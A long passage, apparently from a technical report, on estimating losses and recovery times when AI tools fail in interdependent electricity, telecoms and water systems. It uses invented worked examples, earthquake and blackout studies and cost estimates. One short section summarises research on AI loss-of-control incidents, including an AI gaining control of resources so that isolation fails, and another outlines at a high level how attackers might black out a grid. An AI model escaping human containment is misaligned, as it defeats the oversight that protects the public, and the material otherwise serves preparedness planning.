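A network model can also produce collapses that no set of fixed coefficients would predict. The best-known example is *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, which Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues published in 2010. It models two random networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them, in which every node needs one partner in the other network. A node fails if its partner fails or if it loses its connection to the main part of its own network. When some power stations fail, their partner computers fail too, which cuts other computers off from the main computer network and disables the power stations that depend on them.

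Suppose each node has four links on average. A single random network keeps a large connected part until about 75% of its nodes fail at random. With two interdependent networks, the limit is about 39%. Just below this limit, nearly a third of the nodes still work, but a slightly larger initial failure brings down almost all of them. In the inoperability model, by contrast, a slightly larger initial loss always increases the total loss only slightly.

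Real networks aren't random, and many nodes have batteries or more than one supplier, so analysts shouldn't apply the 39% to an actual grid. The model is most useful as a warning that experience of small outages may be of little help in predicting a large one. To find the limit for a particular region, an analyst would need a list of its nodes, the links within each network and the dependencies between networks. For an AI failure, the list would also have to show which nodes take instructions from the same AI service.

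### Simulating decisions and stocks

An agent-based model simulates each company or person as an "agent" with its own stocks and rules of behaviour. The analyst sets the rules, runs the simulation and watches what happens when the agents react to one another.

Stocks also create thresholds. *The structural interdependencies of industries* used an agent-based model of industries to simulate floods of different severity. A flood expected once in 100 years had a limited effect however the researchers arranged the industries. In a 1,000-year flood, the result depended on how much stock companies held. When stocks were low, shortages spread from industry to industry and delayed reconstruction, causing a long recession, but the economy recovered quickly when stocks were high. An analyst who calculated coefficients from the smaller flood would have concluded that the dependencies between industries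 hardly mattered.

Agent-based models seem well suited to AI failures because so much depends on how people respond. They can include a water company switching off its own AI tool after hearing about a failure at the power company, or ten companies competing for the same tankers. But the analyst needs a rule for each behaviour and may have no evidence to base it on. For example, the analyst may not know how many water companies would switch off a working tool because of a failure elsewhere. According to Sellevåg, agent-based and detailed network-flow models can be quite accurate, but they need a lot of computing power and large amounts of data that analysts can't easily get.

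### Bayesian networks and shared causes

The methods described so far mostly start from a failure and calculate its size, whereas a Bayesian network calculates probabilities. The analyst draws an arrow from each possible cause to its effects, then states how likely each effect is for every combination of its causes. The analyst can therefore easily specify that the water supply will probably survive losing power or telecoms alone, but not both.

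It is also a natural way to represent a shared AI model. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of being faulty in a given week. If it's faulty, the electricity, telecoms and water companies each have a 50% chance of a serious failure, and if it isn't, each has a 1% chance. For simplicity, this example ignores the other dependencies between the companies.

Each company then has about a 1.5% chance of a serious failure. An analyst who treated the three failures as independent would put the chance of all three at 0.015³, or roughly 3 in a million. The actual chance is about 1 in 800, because the model has a 1% chance of being faulty and a faulty model would cause all three failures one time in eight. The independent estimate is too low by a factor of nearly 400, even though the analyst had the right probability for each company.

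The network also works backward from effects to causes. If the electricity company has a serious failure, the chance that the shared model is faulty rises from 1% to about 34%, and the chance of a serious failure at the telecoms company in the same week rises from 1.5% to 17%. A water company that knew this might check its own forecasts straight away.

A Bayesian network can require many probabilities. An effect with three possible causes needs 8, and one with ten needs 1,024, even if each cause either happens or doesn't. An ordinary Bayesian network also can't contain loops, such as the one between electricity and telecoms. A dynamic Bayesian network can represent such loops by repeating the variables at successive times, but Clavijo Mesa and colleagues object that its results are highly subjective because experts have to tune the probabilities, and that the amount of computation limits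 its use for large systems.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What it adds | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inoperability model | Indirect effects across many sectors | One coefficient for each pair of sectors |
| Changing coefficients | Different effects for small and large failures | Network layouts, loads, capacities and connections |
| Network model | Sudden collapse | Every node, link and dependency |
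| Agent-based model | Decisions, stocks and competition for substitutes | Rules of behaviour and stock levels |
| Bayesian network | Shared causes and combinations of failures | A probability for every combination of causes |

Few analysts will have the data to model every sector in detail. A reasonable compromise is to start with the inoperability model, find the inputs that most affect its results, and spend the remaining effort on those. In the power failure, raising water's coefficient for electricity from 0.4 to 0.5 increases its loss from 0.150 to 0.183. The same increase in its coefficient for telecoms adds half as much, so a detailed network model should begin with the electricity supply to the pumps.

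For the shared AI fault, by contrast, water's total loss depends more on its initial loss than on its coefficient for electricity. Raising the coefficient by 0.1 increases the total from 0.51 to 0.55, while raising the initial loss by 0.1 increases it to 0.61. The analyst would therefore probably learn more from a day in the water company's control room, finding out what staff would do with a bad forecast, than from a better map of the grid.

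## Estimating how long recovery takes

In the power failure example, electricity settled at a loss of 0.333, telecoms at 0.167 and water at 0.150. Those levels last only while the AI failure continues. The total service customers lose also depends on how fast each sector recovers afterwards, and a sector can't finish recovering while one of its suppliers is still down.

### The dynamic model

Lian and Haimes (2006), in *Managing the risk of terrorism to interdependent infrastructure systems*, set out a version of the inoperability model that includes time, and applied it to an attack scenario with 59 economic sectors in Virginia. It moves forward in steps, such as days:

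q(t + 1) = q(t) + K[A∗q(t) + c∗ − q(t)]

The sum A∗q(t) + c∗ is the inoperability each sector would have if it adjusted immediately to the current state of its suppliers. The bracketed term is the gap between that level and the sector's current inoperability. K is a matrix with each sector's recovery rate, k, on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A sector with a rate of 0.30 a day closes 30% of its gap each day.

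Few engineers could state a recovery rate, but most can estimate a recovery time. If a sector's suppliers are all working, its inoperability shrinks exponentially, and

k = ln(q(0) / q(τ)) / τ

where τ is the time it takes to get from q(0) to q(τ). (This ignores any direct dependence of a sector on itself, which is usually negligible.) Sellevåg suggests asking how long a sector would take to go from 100% inoperability to 5%. If the answer is 30 days, k is ln(1/0.05) ÷ 30, or about 0.10 a day. The question stops at 5% because an exponential curve never reaches zero. People also struggle to say when the last customer will be back, which is why Miles, Ly and colleagues, in *Restimate*, a study of how people estimate recovery, measured restoration times to 95%.

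In the example, suppose the engineers say 10 days for electricity, 5 for telecoms and 7 for water. The daily rates are then 0.30, 0.60 and 0.43. The AI failure has ended, so c∗ is zero.

| Days after the failure ends | Electricity | Telecoms | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0.243 | 0.167 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.140 | 0.135 |
| 3 | 0.135 | 0.110 | 0.114 |
| 5 | 0.076 | 0.064 | 0.074 |
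| 7 | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| 13 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.009 |

Telecoms and water do not improve on the first day. Electricity's inoperability of 0.333 causes half as much in telecoms, or 0.167, which is already telecoms' current level. Its gap is therefore zero, so even the fastest recovery rate of the three makes no difference. Water's gap is also zero, because 0.4 × 0.333 + 0.1 × 0.167 is 0.150, its current level.

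After that, both sectors improve only as electricity does. Telecoms could cut its loss by 60% a day if the power were on, but its loss ends up shrinking by about 25% a day, as it does for electricity and water. Telecoms therefore takes 12 days to get within 1% of normal output, instead of the four it would take on its own. Water has the smallest loss at the start and the largest by the end of the week.

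Extra repair crews for telecoms would therefore achieve little here. Sellevåg found a similar result in the fictitious 13-sector case after an electricity disruption. Shortening electricity's recovery from seven days to five helped the whole system, but also doing the same for air transport raised the cost by a third for little further gain.

### Mistakes the model makes easy

The engineers must estimate recovery times assuming that power and other supplies are available. If a telecoms manager includes the days spent waiting for electricity, the model will count that wait twice. In *Measuring the Efficacy of Inventory with a Dynamic Input-Output Model*, Barker and Santos use a "repair coefficient" to describe how fast a sector restores its own production, and a separate "resilience coefficient" that also reflects its links to other disrupted sectors.

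Daily steps also make recovery look too fast, because the formula for k assumes continuous repairs, while the table applies each day's repairs all at once. If its suppliers are working, electricity's inoperability should fall from 100% to 5% in 10 days, but it falls to 2.8% with daily steps and 4.9% with hourly steps. Modeling a two-week recovery would also require coefficients for outages longer than the 6 to 12 hours assumed here.

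A more serious problem is that k also controls how fast a sector fails. In the model, a sector that takes a week to repair also takes days to break down, but a real power station can stop in seconds. In one of Sellevåg's runs, a disruption of 0.5 hit electricity for 12 hours. If half the supply had stopped immediately, the loss would have equalled 6 hours of normal output. The run produced a similar total loss, but only 0.9 hours of it fell during the disruption and the other 5.0 came afterwards.

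The indirectly affected sectors in these runs were at their worst about 40 to 80 hours after the start, long after the outage had ended. Sellevåg concludes that sectors will be in different phases of a crisis at the same time. That may well be true, but the timing depends heavily on the seven-day recovery time that Sellevåg gave every sector. It is safer to start from a known loss, as the example does, and use the model only for the recovery.

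### Restoration curves from earthquake engineering

After an earthquake, very little may work for the first week, while crews inspect the damage, order parts and clear the roads. An exponential curve fits this slow start poorly because it rises fastest at the beginning. Earthquake engineers therefore use restoration curves, which give the percentage of normal function at each time after the damage.

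FEMA's *Hazus Earthquake Model Technical Manual* (2024) contains the recovery curves used in Hazus, the US government's software for estimating disaster losses. Most of the utility curves come from ATC-13, a 1985 collection of expert judgments. FEMA fits a normal distribution to each, which produces an S-shaped curve. For a pumping plant with "complete" damage, the distribution has a mean of 35 days and a standard deviation of 18 days. The table compares this curve with an exponential one that reaches 95% recovery on the same day, about nine weeks after the earthquake.

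| Days after the earthquake | Function on FEMA's curve | Function on an exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% | 13% |
| 7 | 6% | 28% |
| 30 | 40% | 75% |
| 90 | 100% | 98% |

The lost service adds up to about 35 days of normal output on FEMA's curve and 22 on the exponential curve. An analyst who asked only for the 95% time would underestimate the loss by nearly 40%.

FEMA's curves also give some odd results. A telephone exchange with damage "beyond repair" to its switching equipment is 16% functional on the first day, because the standard deviation, 40 days, equals the mean and so part of the normal curve falls before the earthquake. Hazus accounts for other utilities' dependence on power only "marginally", in FEMA's word. Its recovery curves have a more realistic shape than the dynamic model's, but its links between sectors are much weaker.

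Experts may not give a recovery curve a realistic shape unless asked. Miles and colleagues had 33 students and 22 professionals estimate how electricity, water and gas would return after a disaster in a fictional town. None of the students deliberately drew a nonlinear recovery curve, whereas 64% of the professionals and 77% of the engineers among them did. Because the town is fictional, nobody can say whose estimates were best. It would be easy to ask experts when service would reach 25%, 50% and 95%, and those three times are enough to distinguish an S-shaped recovery from an exponential one.

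Miles and colleagues report that the recovery times in three earlier earthquake plans, for San Francisco, Washington State and Oregon, sometimes differed by more than 1,000 days, even after adjustments to make them comparable.

### Recovery times that depend on each other: New Zealand

Davies, Zorn and colleagues (2021), in *Infrastructure Failure Propagations and Recovery Strategies from an Alpine Fault Earthquake Scenario*, asked operators on New Zealand's South Island how they would recover from a magnitude 8 earthquake. Staff from Westpower, the West Coast's electricity company, expected to restore mains power to the small town of Franz Josef within a month if a local power plant was still running. The Westpower staff met before the road operators did, so they had to assume damaged roads would not delay repairs.

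The road operators then said that all ground transport to the West Coast would stop for weeks, and that restoring limited public access to Franz Josef might take up to six months. Westpower also expected to run out of poles, fuel and other supplies within a week without deliveries. A month was therefore a reasonable estimate for the repair work, but a poor estimate of when power would be restored.

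An analyst who had asked each company separately would have put the one-month estimate into the model unchanged. In New Zealand, a later workshop brought everyone together. Participants discussed repairing local roads first so that electricity crews could get through, and realised that local road contractors might be more useful repairing the town's own infrastructure than trying to reopen the highways. The telecoms companies had not attended the workshop on dependencies, which limited any estimate of their recovery.

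Davies and colleagues also ran a network model of the earthquake. Failures in other networks accounted for 58% of disruptions to users at first, 74% after a month and 27% after six months. By then, most of the remaining disruption came from damage within each network, such as broken roads.

### Stocks, crews and restart order

Inventory can delay or prevent the harm from a failure. Barker and Santos include this effect in the dynamic model by separating what a sector produces from what it delivers, so that a company that has stopped producing can still supply customers from its inventory. For electricity, they count backup generators as inventory.

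Suppose the water company in the example builds extra tanks that hold half a day's normal supply. Its shortfall over the first three days totals 0.435 of a day's supply (0.150 + 0.150 + 0.135). The tanks would last until the middle of the fourth day, when the shortfall is down to 0.11, and customers would notice nothing until then. The company would have to refill the tanks afterwards. If the experts had already allowed for these tanks in their coefficients, the analyst would count them twice.

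Barker and Santos point out that companies often keep stocks low to save money. *Inoperability Input-Output modelling* (2016), a paper from the European Commission's research centre, extends their model with a method for deciding how much stock each sector should hold. Plans that an AI service has already made can also act as a buffer. If a service that plans pumping a day ahead fails at noon, staff can follow the existing plan until it runs out.

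Repair crews are harder to fit into the model, because K gives every sector its own rate even though two sectors may share a contractor. FEMA's method for water pipes assumes that one worker can repair one leak or half a break a day in a smaller pipe. One worker would need 212 days to repair the 52 leaks and 80 breaks in the manual's example. A hundred workers would finish in just over two days, but if 75 of them were busy restoring electricity, the other 25 would need about eight and a half. *Multi-infrastructure restoration modeling to support regional planning for recovery following earthquakes* (Deelstra, 2023) presents a simplified model of water, wastewater and power in Metro Vancouver that includes repair resources and priorities without needing the operators' full models.

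Some services also need each other to restart. *'End to End' Linkage Structure for Integrated Impact Assessment of Infrastructure Networks* (Imtiaz, Uma and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Wellington, where water pumps need electricity, some electrical equipment needs cooling water, and crews need roads to reach either. In the dynamic model, two sectors like these slow each other down, but both always recover. In reality, both can stay down until someone brings in a portable generator. Waiting can also make a restart harder. Westpower's substations had about a week of backup power, and its staff warned that they might be unable to restore a substation once this ran out.

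The analyst can ask each operator what it needs to start, as well as what it needs to keep running, and then write out a restart order by hand. If a grid operator and the data centre that runs its AI tool depend on each other, someone has to know how to restart the grid without the tool.

### The stages of recovery from an AI failure

An AI failure may leave every pipe and cable intact, so crew numbers and road access matter less. The delays come from finding out what went wrong and deciding when to trust the system again. The table gives invented recovery times for a water company whose AI pump-scheduling tool goes wrong after an update.

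| Stage | What has to happen | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Staff notice that the tanks are emptier than the tool predicted | 2 days |
| Attribution | Engineers rule out a leak, a faulty sensor and an intruder | 8 hours |
| Isolation | Staff disconnect the tool from the pumps | 15 minutes |
| Rollback | The vendor restores the previous version | 1 hour |
| Verification | The tool makes schedules that staff compare with their own but do not use | 3 weeks |
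| Return to service | The tool takes over one pumping station at a time | 1 week |

From isolation until the tool takes over again, the company relies on manual fallback.

Somani, Friedman and colleagues examine the early stages of the more extreme case, losing control of a general-purpose AI, in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (RAND, July 2025). They found no consensus on the best warning signs, which slows detection. They also found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, so people could recognise the problem and still lose time deciding who should act. Isolating the system may not work if it has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices.

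Somani and colleagues recommend agreed detection criteria, escalation procedures that developers practise regularly, and fast, flexible containment measures. A water company could apply the same advice on a smaller scale. Its night supervisor should know who has the authority to disconnect the scheduling tool, because 15 minutes is realistic only if nobody has to call the chief executive first.

### Quick rollback, slow trust

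Rolling back software can take minutes, but it only restores an earlier version. If the tool failed because customers' water use had changed, the earlier version will fail too. If the tool was an agent that changed settings on other equipment, the rollback doesn't undo those changes, and engineers have to find and check each one.

Even if the earlier version is sound, it takes a long time to show that serious errors are rare. A tool that makes a serious error on one day in 100 has a 37% chance of getting through 100 days without one. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one day in 100, the company would need about 300 days without a serious error. The vendor can run the tool on 300 days of old data in an afternoon, but that data may not include the conditions that caused the failure, and the test can't show how staff or other systems would have reacted to the tool's advice.

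Three weeks of verification is therefore a compromise, and a cautious manager may extend it. The manager who approves the tool's return will take the blame if it fails again, while the whole company shares the cost of another week of manual work. That manager has even less reason to hurry if nobody has explained the original error.

A common-cause failure can also delay verification more than rollback. A vendor can restore the earlier version for 100 customers almost as easily as for one, but each customer then has to test it with its own equipment and data, and they may all want help from the same few specialists. The last customer could start using the tool again weeks after the vendor announces that it has fixed the fault.

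### Running the service by hand

The analyst needs separate recovery times for the AI system and the service, because customers mostly care about when the service recovers. If staff can do the AI tool's work well, the water supply can recover within days of isolating the tool, even if the tool stays off for a month. In the model, c∗ drops to zero as soon as manual operation is good enough.

If manual operation is worse than the tool, c∗ stays above zero. Suppose staff in the three-sector example schedule power stations by hand, and electricity still has an initial loss of 0.03, a tenth of the original 0.30. Since the model is linear, the sectors' losses settle at a tenth of their earlier levels, or 0.033, 0.017 and 0.015. No sector gets within 1% of normal output until the tool returns or the staff improve.

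Staff who no longer practise will start from a higher c∗, and there may be too few of them. California's grid operator, for example, has AI agents analyse more than 500 outage requests a night. If an engineer needed ten minutes for each, the work would take 83 hours, or about ten people for an eight-hour shift. The operator still has human reviewers, who keep some of the skill, but an organisation that has cut those ten jobs would need time to refill them.

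Lack of practice also slows detection, since people who never schedule pumps themselves are less likely to notice a strange schedule. An analyst who treats detection time and the quality of manual fallback as independent will underestimate the chance that both are bad. In the worst case, a company has no workable fallback and must either stop the service or run a tool it does not trust. It will probably run the tool and cut verification short, which risks a second failure. Regular manual shifts would reduce these risks, but they would also reduce the savings that justified buying the tool.

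A single estimate of recovery time can hide how much the possible outcomes of an AI failure differ. Suppose there is an 80% chance that rollback fixes the fault and service returns in a day, and a 20% chance that the fault lies in the data and takes 30 days to fix. The average is 6.8 days, which describes neither outcome. A company that used it to arrange a week of extra staff would have a 20% chance of needing them for more than three weeks longer. Lian and Haimes let recovery fluctuate at random to represent short-term uncertainty, but small fluctuations around an average of a week would miss both outcomes. Running the model once for each outcome and keeping the results separate is better.

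## From lost service to losses, with ranges

The dynamic model gives each sector's inoperability on each day of the recovery. Adding up a sector's daily values gives its lost service, measured in full days of normal output. In the three-sector example, the totals are about 1.30 days of electricity, 0.93 of telecoms and 0.96 of water.

As a quick check, each sector's total should equal its starting loss divided by its recovery rate, plus a share of each supplier's total. For electricity, the first term is 0.333 ÷ 0.30, or 1.11, and telecoms adds 0.2 × 0.93, or 0.19. Doubling every recovery time halves every recovery rate and so doubles all three totals.

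The count of lost service starts when the AI failure ends. Each earlier day with the sectors at their settled levels adds another 0.333, 0.167 and 0.150 of a day of lost service. A failure that took four days to end would therefore cause more lost electricity before it ended than during the whole recovery.

### People, money and lives

Suppose the region has 5 million people, an invented figure like the rest of the example. The losses are then about 6.5 million person-days without electricity, 4.6 million without telecoms and 4.8 million without water. Adding these figures would overstate the number of person-days with at least one service missing, because many households lose all three at once. The electricity total would also be the same whether everyone lost power for 1.3 days or 500,000 people lost it for 13 days.

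The simplest way to estimate economic loss is to multiply each sector's inoperability by its planned output. Jonkeren, Ward and colleagues did this in *Economic impact assessment of Critical Infrastructure failure in the EU* for the blackout of September 2003, which cut off about 45 million people in Italy for 1.5 to 18 hours. They estimated a loss of €123 million across 56 industries, or less than €3 a person. They note that input-output models are generally expected to give an upper bound, but this estimate looks low for an upper bound. The blackout's 3 a.m. start helps explain the low figure, and the coefficients came from national accounts, which can understate dependence on electricity.

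Deaths need a separate calculation. In the United States, roughly 25 people in every million die on an ordinary day. If losing power in January raised that rate by a fifth (another invented figure), 6.5 million person-days without power would lead to just over 30 extra deaths. The increase would probably be larger for people on their tenth day without heating than on their first, so the analyst needs to know how long people went without power as well as the total person-days.

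The three measures can rank the same events differently, as these invented cases show.

| Event | Person-days | Economic loss | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million people lose mobile service for 8 hours | 1 million | $50 million | 1 |
| A business district of 600,000 people loses power for 12 hours | 300,000 | $200 million | 0 |
| A rural valley of 30,000 people loses power for 10 days in January | 300,000 | $30 million | 5 |

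An analyst could combine the columns by putting a price on each death, but much of the ranking would then depend on that price. Jonkeren and colleagues explain that European Union rules for identifying critical infrastructure have separate criteria for casualties, economic effects and effects on the public, which include physical suffering and loss of confidence.

### The value of lost electricity

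A household pays perhaps 20 cents for a kilowatt-hour of electricity, but losing one unexpectedly costs it much more. Economists call this cost the value of lost load. Researchers usually measure it as ORNL's *Analysis shows power outages cost US electricity customers billions* describes, by asking households what they would pay to avoid an outage and by calculating businesses' lost production and other direct costs.

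The value varies widely between customers. An estimate based on a survey of 267 business locations in Austria put it at $37 per kilowatt-hour for shops and wholesalers in a 48-hour outage, $3 for manufacturers and $2 for households. The earlier scenario used an invented average of $10 per kilowatt-hour, or $10,000 per megawatt-hour. If the region in the example normally uses 200,000 megawatt-hours a day, losing 1.30 days costs $2.6 billion at that price. Using the Austrian figures, the same amount of lost electricity would cost about $0.6 billion if only homes were cut off and about $9.6 billion if only shops were. A grid operator who wanted to minimise the economic loss would therefore cut off homes first, which is likely to cause the most deaths on a freezing night.

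The value also changes with the length of the outage. For shops it fell from $81 per kilowatt-hour in a 4-hour outage to $37 in a 48-hour one, because the first hour causes the most damage. For households it rose from $1.70 to $2.21.

Hardly anyone has good figures for the cost of long outages. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, runs the Interruption Cost Estimate Calculator, a public website that covers local outages of up to 24 hours. The February 2026 version draws on 15 customer surveys covering the territories of 30 electricity distributors. These surveys are a sound basis for estimating the cost of an evening outage caused by a faulty forecast, but not the cost of two weeks without power across several states. Berkeley Lab acknowledges that little is known about the full cost of such events, especially the indirect costs, and has proposed using customers' survey answers to calibrate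 a model of the regional economy. *Estimates of the Economic Impacts of Long-Duration, Widespread Power Disruptions* used a survey in Puerto Rico, where many customers have lived through single outages of more than a month.

### Losses counted twice and losses made up later

The $2.6 billion probably includes some of the harm from losing telecoms and water. A householder who says what she would pay to avoid a power cut may be thinking of losing her water supply too. Adding a separate price for lost water would then count that harm twice. It is safer to price only the electricity, or to price each service by asking what its loss would cost if the others kept working.

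Adding up companies' lost sales can also overstate the loss. Suppose a bakery fails to sell $100 of bread, for which it would have bought $40 of flour from a mill. Together the two companies lose $140 of sales, but the economy loses only $100 of output. The analyst can avoid this by adding up lost value added instead, where value added is a company's sales minus what it buys from other companies.

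Analysts can also count damaged equipment twice. Jonkeren and colleagues give the example of a machine with one year of life left. Its loss costs either the price of a similar machine or the output it would have produced that year, but not both, because the price already reflects the output. This matters when analysts borrow costs from natural disasters. Stix and colleagues used Hurricane Maria and Hurricane Sandy, which hit 22 million people in New York and New Jersey, to price one of their loss-of-control scenarios. They scaled each hurricane's costs up to the whole United States. Hurricane costs include damage to homes, which most AI failures would not cause.

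Businesses can make up some lost output later. A factory that loses a day can run extra shifts, and a family that couldn't buy a sofa during the outage may buy it a few days later. If the factory can work 10% above its normal rate, it needs 10 days to make up for one lost day. After a 20-day outage it would need 200 days, and many of its customers would have gone elsewhere by then. A restaurant can't make up much of even one lost evening. Analysts can reduce their loss estimates to account for recovered output, unless the value of lost load came from businesses that had already subtracted what they expected to recover.

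Harm can grow faster than the length of an outage, partly because lost work is easier to make up after a short one. Batteries, generator fuel, medicines and stored water also run out, often at about the same time, and companies that would wait a week for a supplier may switch to another after a month.

### "Business Blackout": the effect of outage length

*Business Blackout* (Lloyd's, 2015) is the best-known attempt to estimate the cost of outages of different lengths. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published it with the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies. In the scenario, attackers plant malware in the control rooms of power stations in the northeastern United States. One day in July, the malware destroys or damages 50 generators, and 93 million people in 15 states and Washington DC lose power. Lloyd's considered the scenario improbable but technologically possible.

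The researchers drew a recovery curve for each of three versions and measured the area under it, as the three-sector example adds up daily losses. They multiplied the undelivered electricity by the Austrian values of lost load to get direct losses. To estimate the wider effects, they put shocks to consumption, labour, exports and confidence into a model of the whole economy and compared five years of output with and without the blackout. The last row of the table is the five-year loss divided by 93 million people and by the outage-days.

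| | Standard version | Longer version | Extreme version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to restore 90% of power | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Full outage-days for the region | 3.78 | 8.08 | 13.83 |
| Direct losses | $61 billion | $130 billion | $223 billion |
| Five-year loss of economic output | $243 billion | $544 billion | $1,024 billion |
| Five-year loss per person-day | $691 | $724 | $796 |

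Between the standard and extreme versions, the five-year loss rises by a factor of 4.2 and the number of outage-days by a factor of 3.7, so the loss grows only a little faster than the lost service. Restoration time only doubles, and much of the gap between that and the growth in losses comes from the shape of the recovery curves. Some of the acceleration is also assumed, since the researchers set the fall in confidence at 5%, 10% and 20%. The extreme version also damages 100 generators instead of 50, so outage length isn't the only thing that changes.

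Direct losses in the Lloyd's study work out at $173 per person-day in all three versions, because the researchers applied the 48-hour value of lost load throughout. These direct losses therefore do not show the pattern Lloyd's describes, in which each extra day of outage adds less to direct losses and more to indirect ones. The researchers called their choice a worst case because, they said, the value falls as outages get longer, but for households it was still rising at 48 hours.

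For the standard version, the main report gives 7.2 terawatt-hours of undelivered electricity at average demand, but Lloyd's technical appendix gives 9.9. Only the appendix figure reproduces the $61 billion.

Water supply and waste management account for only $0.07 billion of that $61 billion, less than mining, so a government that used the economic table to decide which services to protect would put water last. Yet in the story, a chemical leak into the water supply makes 10,000 people ill, and sewage contaminates a supply that serves 2 million. Lloyd's also describes deaths in nursing homes and hospital generator failures but does not estimate how many people die.

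### GovAI's $100 billion blackout

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (Matthew van der Merwe, GovAI, July 2026) works from losses back to lost service. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, started with $100 billion of economic damage from an AI-enabled attack and estimated that the attack would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week. That would be four orders of magnitude more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. Dividing the damage by 700 million person-days without power gives about $143 per person-day.

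That is close to Lloyd's direct loss of $173, but only about a fifth of its five-year loss of $691. At the higher figure, a power outage affecting 100 million people would cause $100 billion of damage in a day and a half. A dollar threshold is therefore hard to interpret unless its author says which losses count.

GovAI then analysed two ways attackers could cause such a blackout. They could physically damage critical equipment, or trigger a cascading blackout and keep the power from coming back. GovAI found no single technical step that would hold attackers up in either case. The main obstacle seemed to be organisational, because they would have to combine many different skills to attack dozens or even hundreds of targets.

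GovAI concluded that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly precautions aimed only at this threat. An AI system that let less skilled attackers do so much damage would probably pose worse risks in other fields. The most capable states may already be able to mount such an attack, but fear of retaliation or escalation seems to restrain them outside of war. How much AI help would add to the risk is therefore unclear. Attacks causing $10 billion of damage look qualitatively easier, and GovAI thinks they may make more useful thresholds. At the same rate, $10 billion corresponds to 10 million people without power for a week.

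### From attacks to accidents

The prices per person-day and the effects of outage length carry over to AI failures fairly well, because spoiled food costs the same whether a hacker or a forecasting tool cut off the power. One exception is the loss of confidence that Lloyd's model includes, which might be smaller if the cause was a software bug that the vendor had already fixed.

Some of the recovery in Lloyd's scenario also applies to AI failures. Parts of New York City stay without power for up to two weeks because power companies will not reconnect their generators until they know what damaged the others. Engineers could hesitate in the same way after an unexplained AI failure. But the attackers in the scenario use malware to disable safety systems and then destroy generators by repeatedly connecting them out of step with the grid. A faulty AI tool would usually leave those safety systems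 working, so the analyst should not copy the number of damaged generators or their months-long repair times.

The obstacles GovAI describes apply only to attackers. An AI failure can reach hundreds of sites without anyone coordinating it if they all install the same update, and the threat of retaliation does nothing to prevent it. But once engineers have isolated the tool, nobody is working to keep the power off. The lower threshold still makes sense for accidents, but for a different reason. An ordinary malfunction is much more likely to cause a short regional blackout than a national one lasting a week.

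### Monte Carlo simulation

The totals of 1.30, 0.93 and 0.96 days come from the experts' middle estimates, but the experts also gave low and high ones. The table shows telecoms' total loss in days if its coefficient for electricity is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 and all recovery times are half, equal to or double the middle estimates. The starting losses are recalculated for each coefficient.

| Telecoms' coefficient for electricity | Recovery times halved | Recovery times as estimated | Recovery times doubled |
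|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 1.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 1.70 | 3.41 |

If the middle value of each input has a 50% chance and the low and high values 25% each, the average loss is 1.14 days, over a fifth more than the 0.93 days from the middle estimates. The chance that telecoms loses more than 1.5 days is 31%. An analyst could not get either figure from a single run of the model.

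The example has eight uncertain inputs: the initial loss, four coefficients and three recovery times. Testing only three values for each would require 6,561 combinations, and the experts' ranges contain far more than three values. Monte Carlo simulation tests a random sample of combinations instead. A computer draws a random value for each input from the distribution the experts gave, runs the model and records the losses. It repeats this perhaps 10,000 times and sorts the results. The 500th smallest and the 500th largest mark the ends of a 90% range.

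The most common mistake is to draw every input independently. If each of the three recovery times has a 25% chance of being double the estimate, independent draws double all three in only about one run in 64. But a shared shortage of repair crews, or a common AI fault that every company has to verify, could delay all the sectors together, and the true chance might be nearer to one in four. With independent draws, long delays in one sector are often offset by short delays in another, so the top of the range comes out too low. The analyst can instead draw one number for the shared delay and apply it to every sector.

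Running the model more times makes the range smoother but no more accurate. The range reflects the experts' uncertainty about the inputs but not errors in the model itself, such as using a fixed coefficient for a dependency that has a threshold.

### Which number deserves most effort

To find out which inputs matter, the analyst can change one at a time and see what happens to the totals.

| Change | Electricity | Telecoms | Water |
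|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Every recovery time doubled | 2.60 | 1.85 | 1.92 |
| Only electricity's recovery time doubled | 2.53 | 1.55 | 1.52 |
| Only telecoms' recovery time doubled | 1.36 | 1.24 | 1.02 |
| Only water's recovery time doubled | 1.30 | 0.93 | 1.31 |
| Telecoms' coefficient for electricity raised from 0.5 to 0.8 | 1.53 | 1.70 | 1.18 |

Electricity's recovery time deserves the most careful estimate. Doubling it nearly doubles the loss of electricity and increases the losses of water and telecoms by more than half, and an error of that size is easy to make. It also adds more to water's loss than doubling water's own recovery time does. Someone concerned mainly with telecoms, such as the manager of an emergency call centre, would have reason to start with the coefficient, because changing it adds more to telecoms' loss than doubling electricity's recovery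 time does.

An input matters if the result is sensitive to it and the experts are unsure of its value. The initial loss of 0.30 strongly affects the result, but the scenario fixes it. In a real case, the operator would have to estimate that loss and how long staff would need to isolate the AI tool and run the service without it. If that time could be anywhere from an hour to a week, it would matter more than any number in the table.

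Sensitivity can also affect which protection to buy. *Uncertainty Analysis of Interdependencies in Dynamic Infrastructure Recovery* (2009) extends the dynamic model to compare preparedness measures by the loss that remains with each one and by how much that loss changes if the coefficients are wrong. A water company might reasonably choose generators over a second telecoms contract, even though the generators leave a slightly higher expected loss, if the case for the contract depends on a coefficient nobody has been able to test.

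The price per person-day may be the least reliable number in a dollar estimate. The example's 6.5 million person-days without electricity cost about $0.9 billion at GovAI's rate and $4.5 billion at Lloyd's five-year rate, a wider gap than doubling every recovery time would produce.

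## What the AI incident record contains and lacks

The three-sector example gives the losses if the AI failure happens. To calculate an expected annual loss, an analyst also needs to know how often such failures happen, and the obvious way to find out is to count past ones. By the end of 2026, public databases held thousands of reports of harm involving AI, but these reports are a poor guide to how often AI failures interrupt essential services or how long the interruptions last.

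### Three public databases

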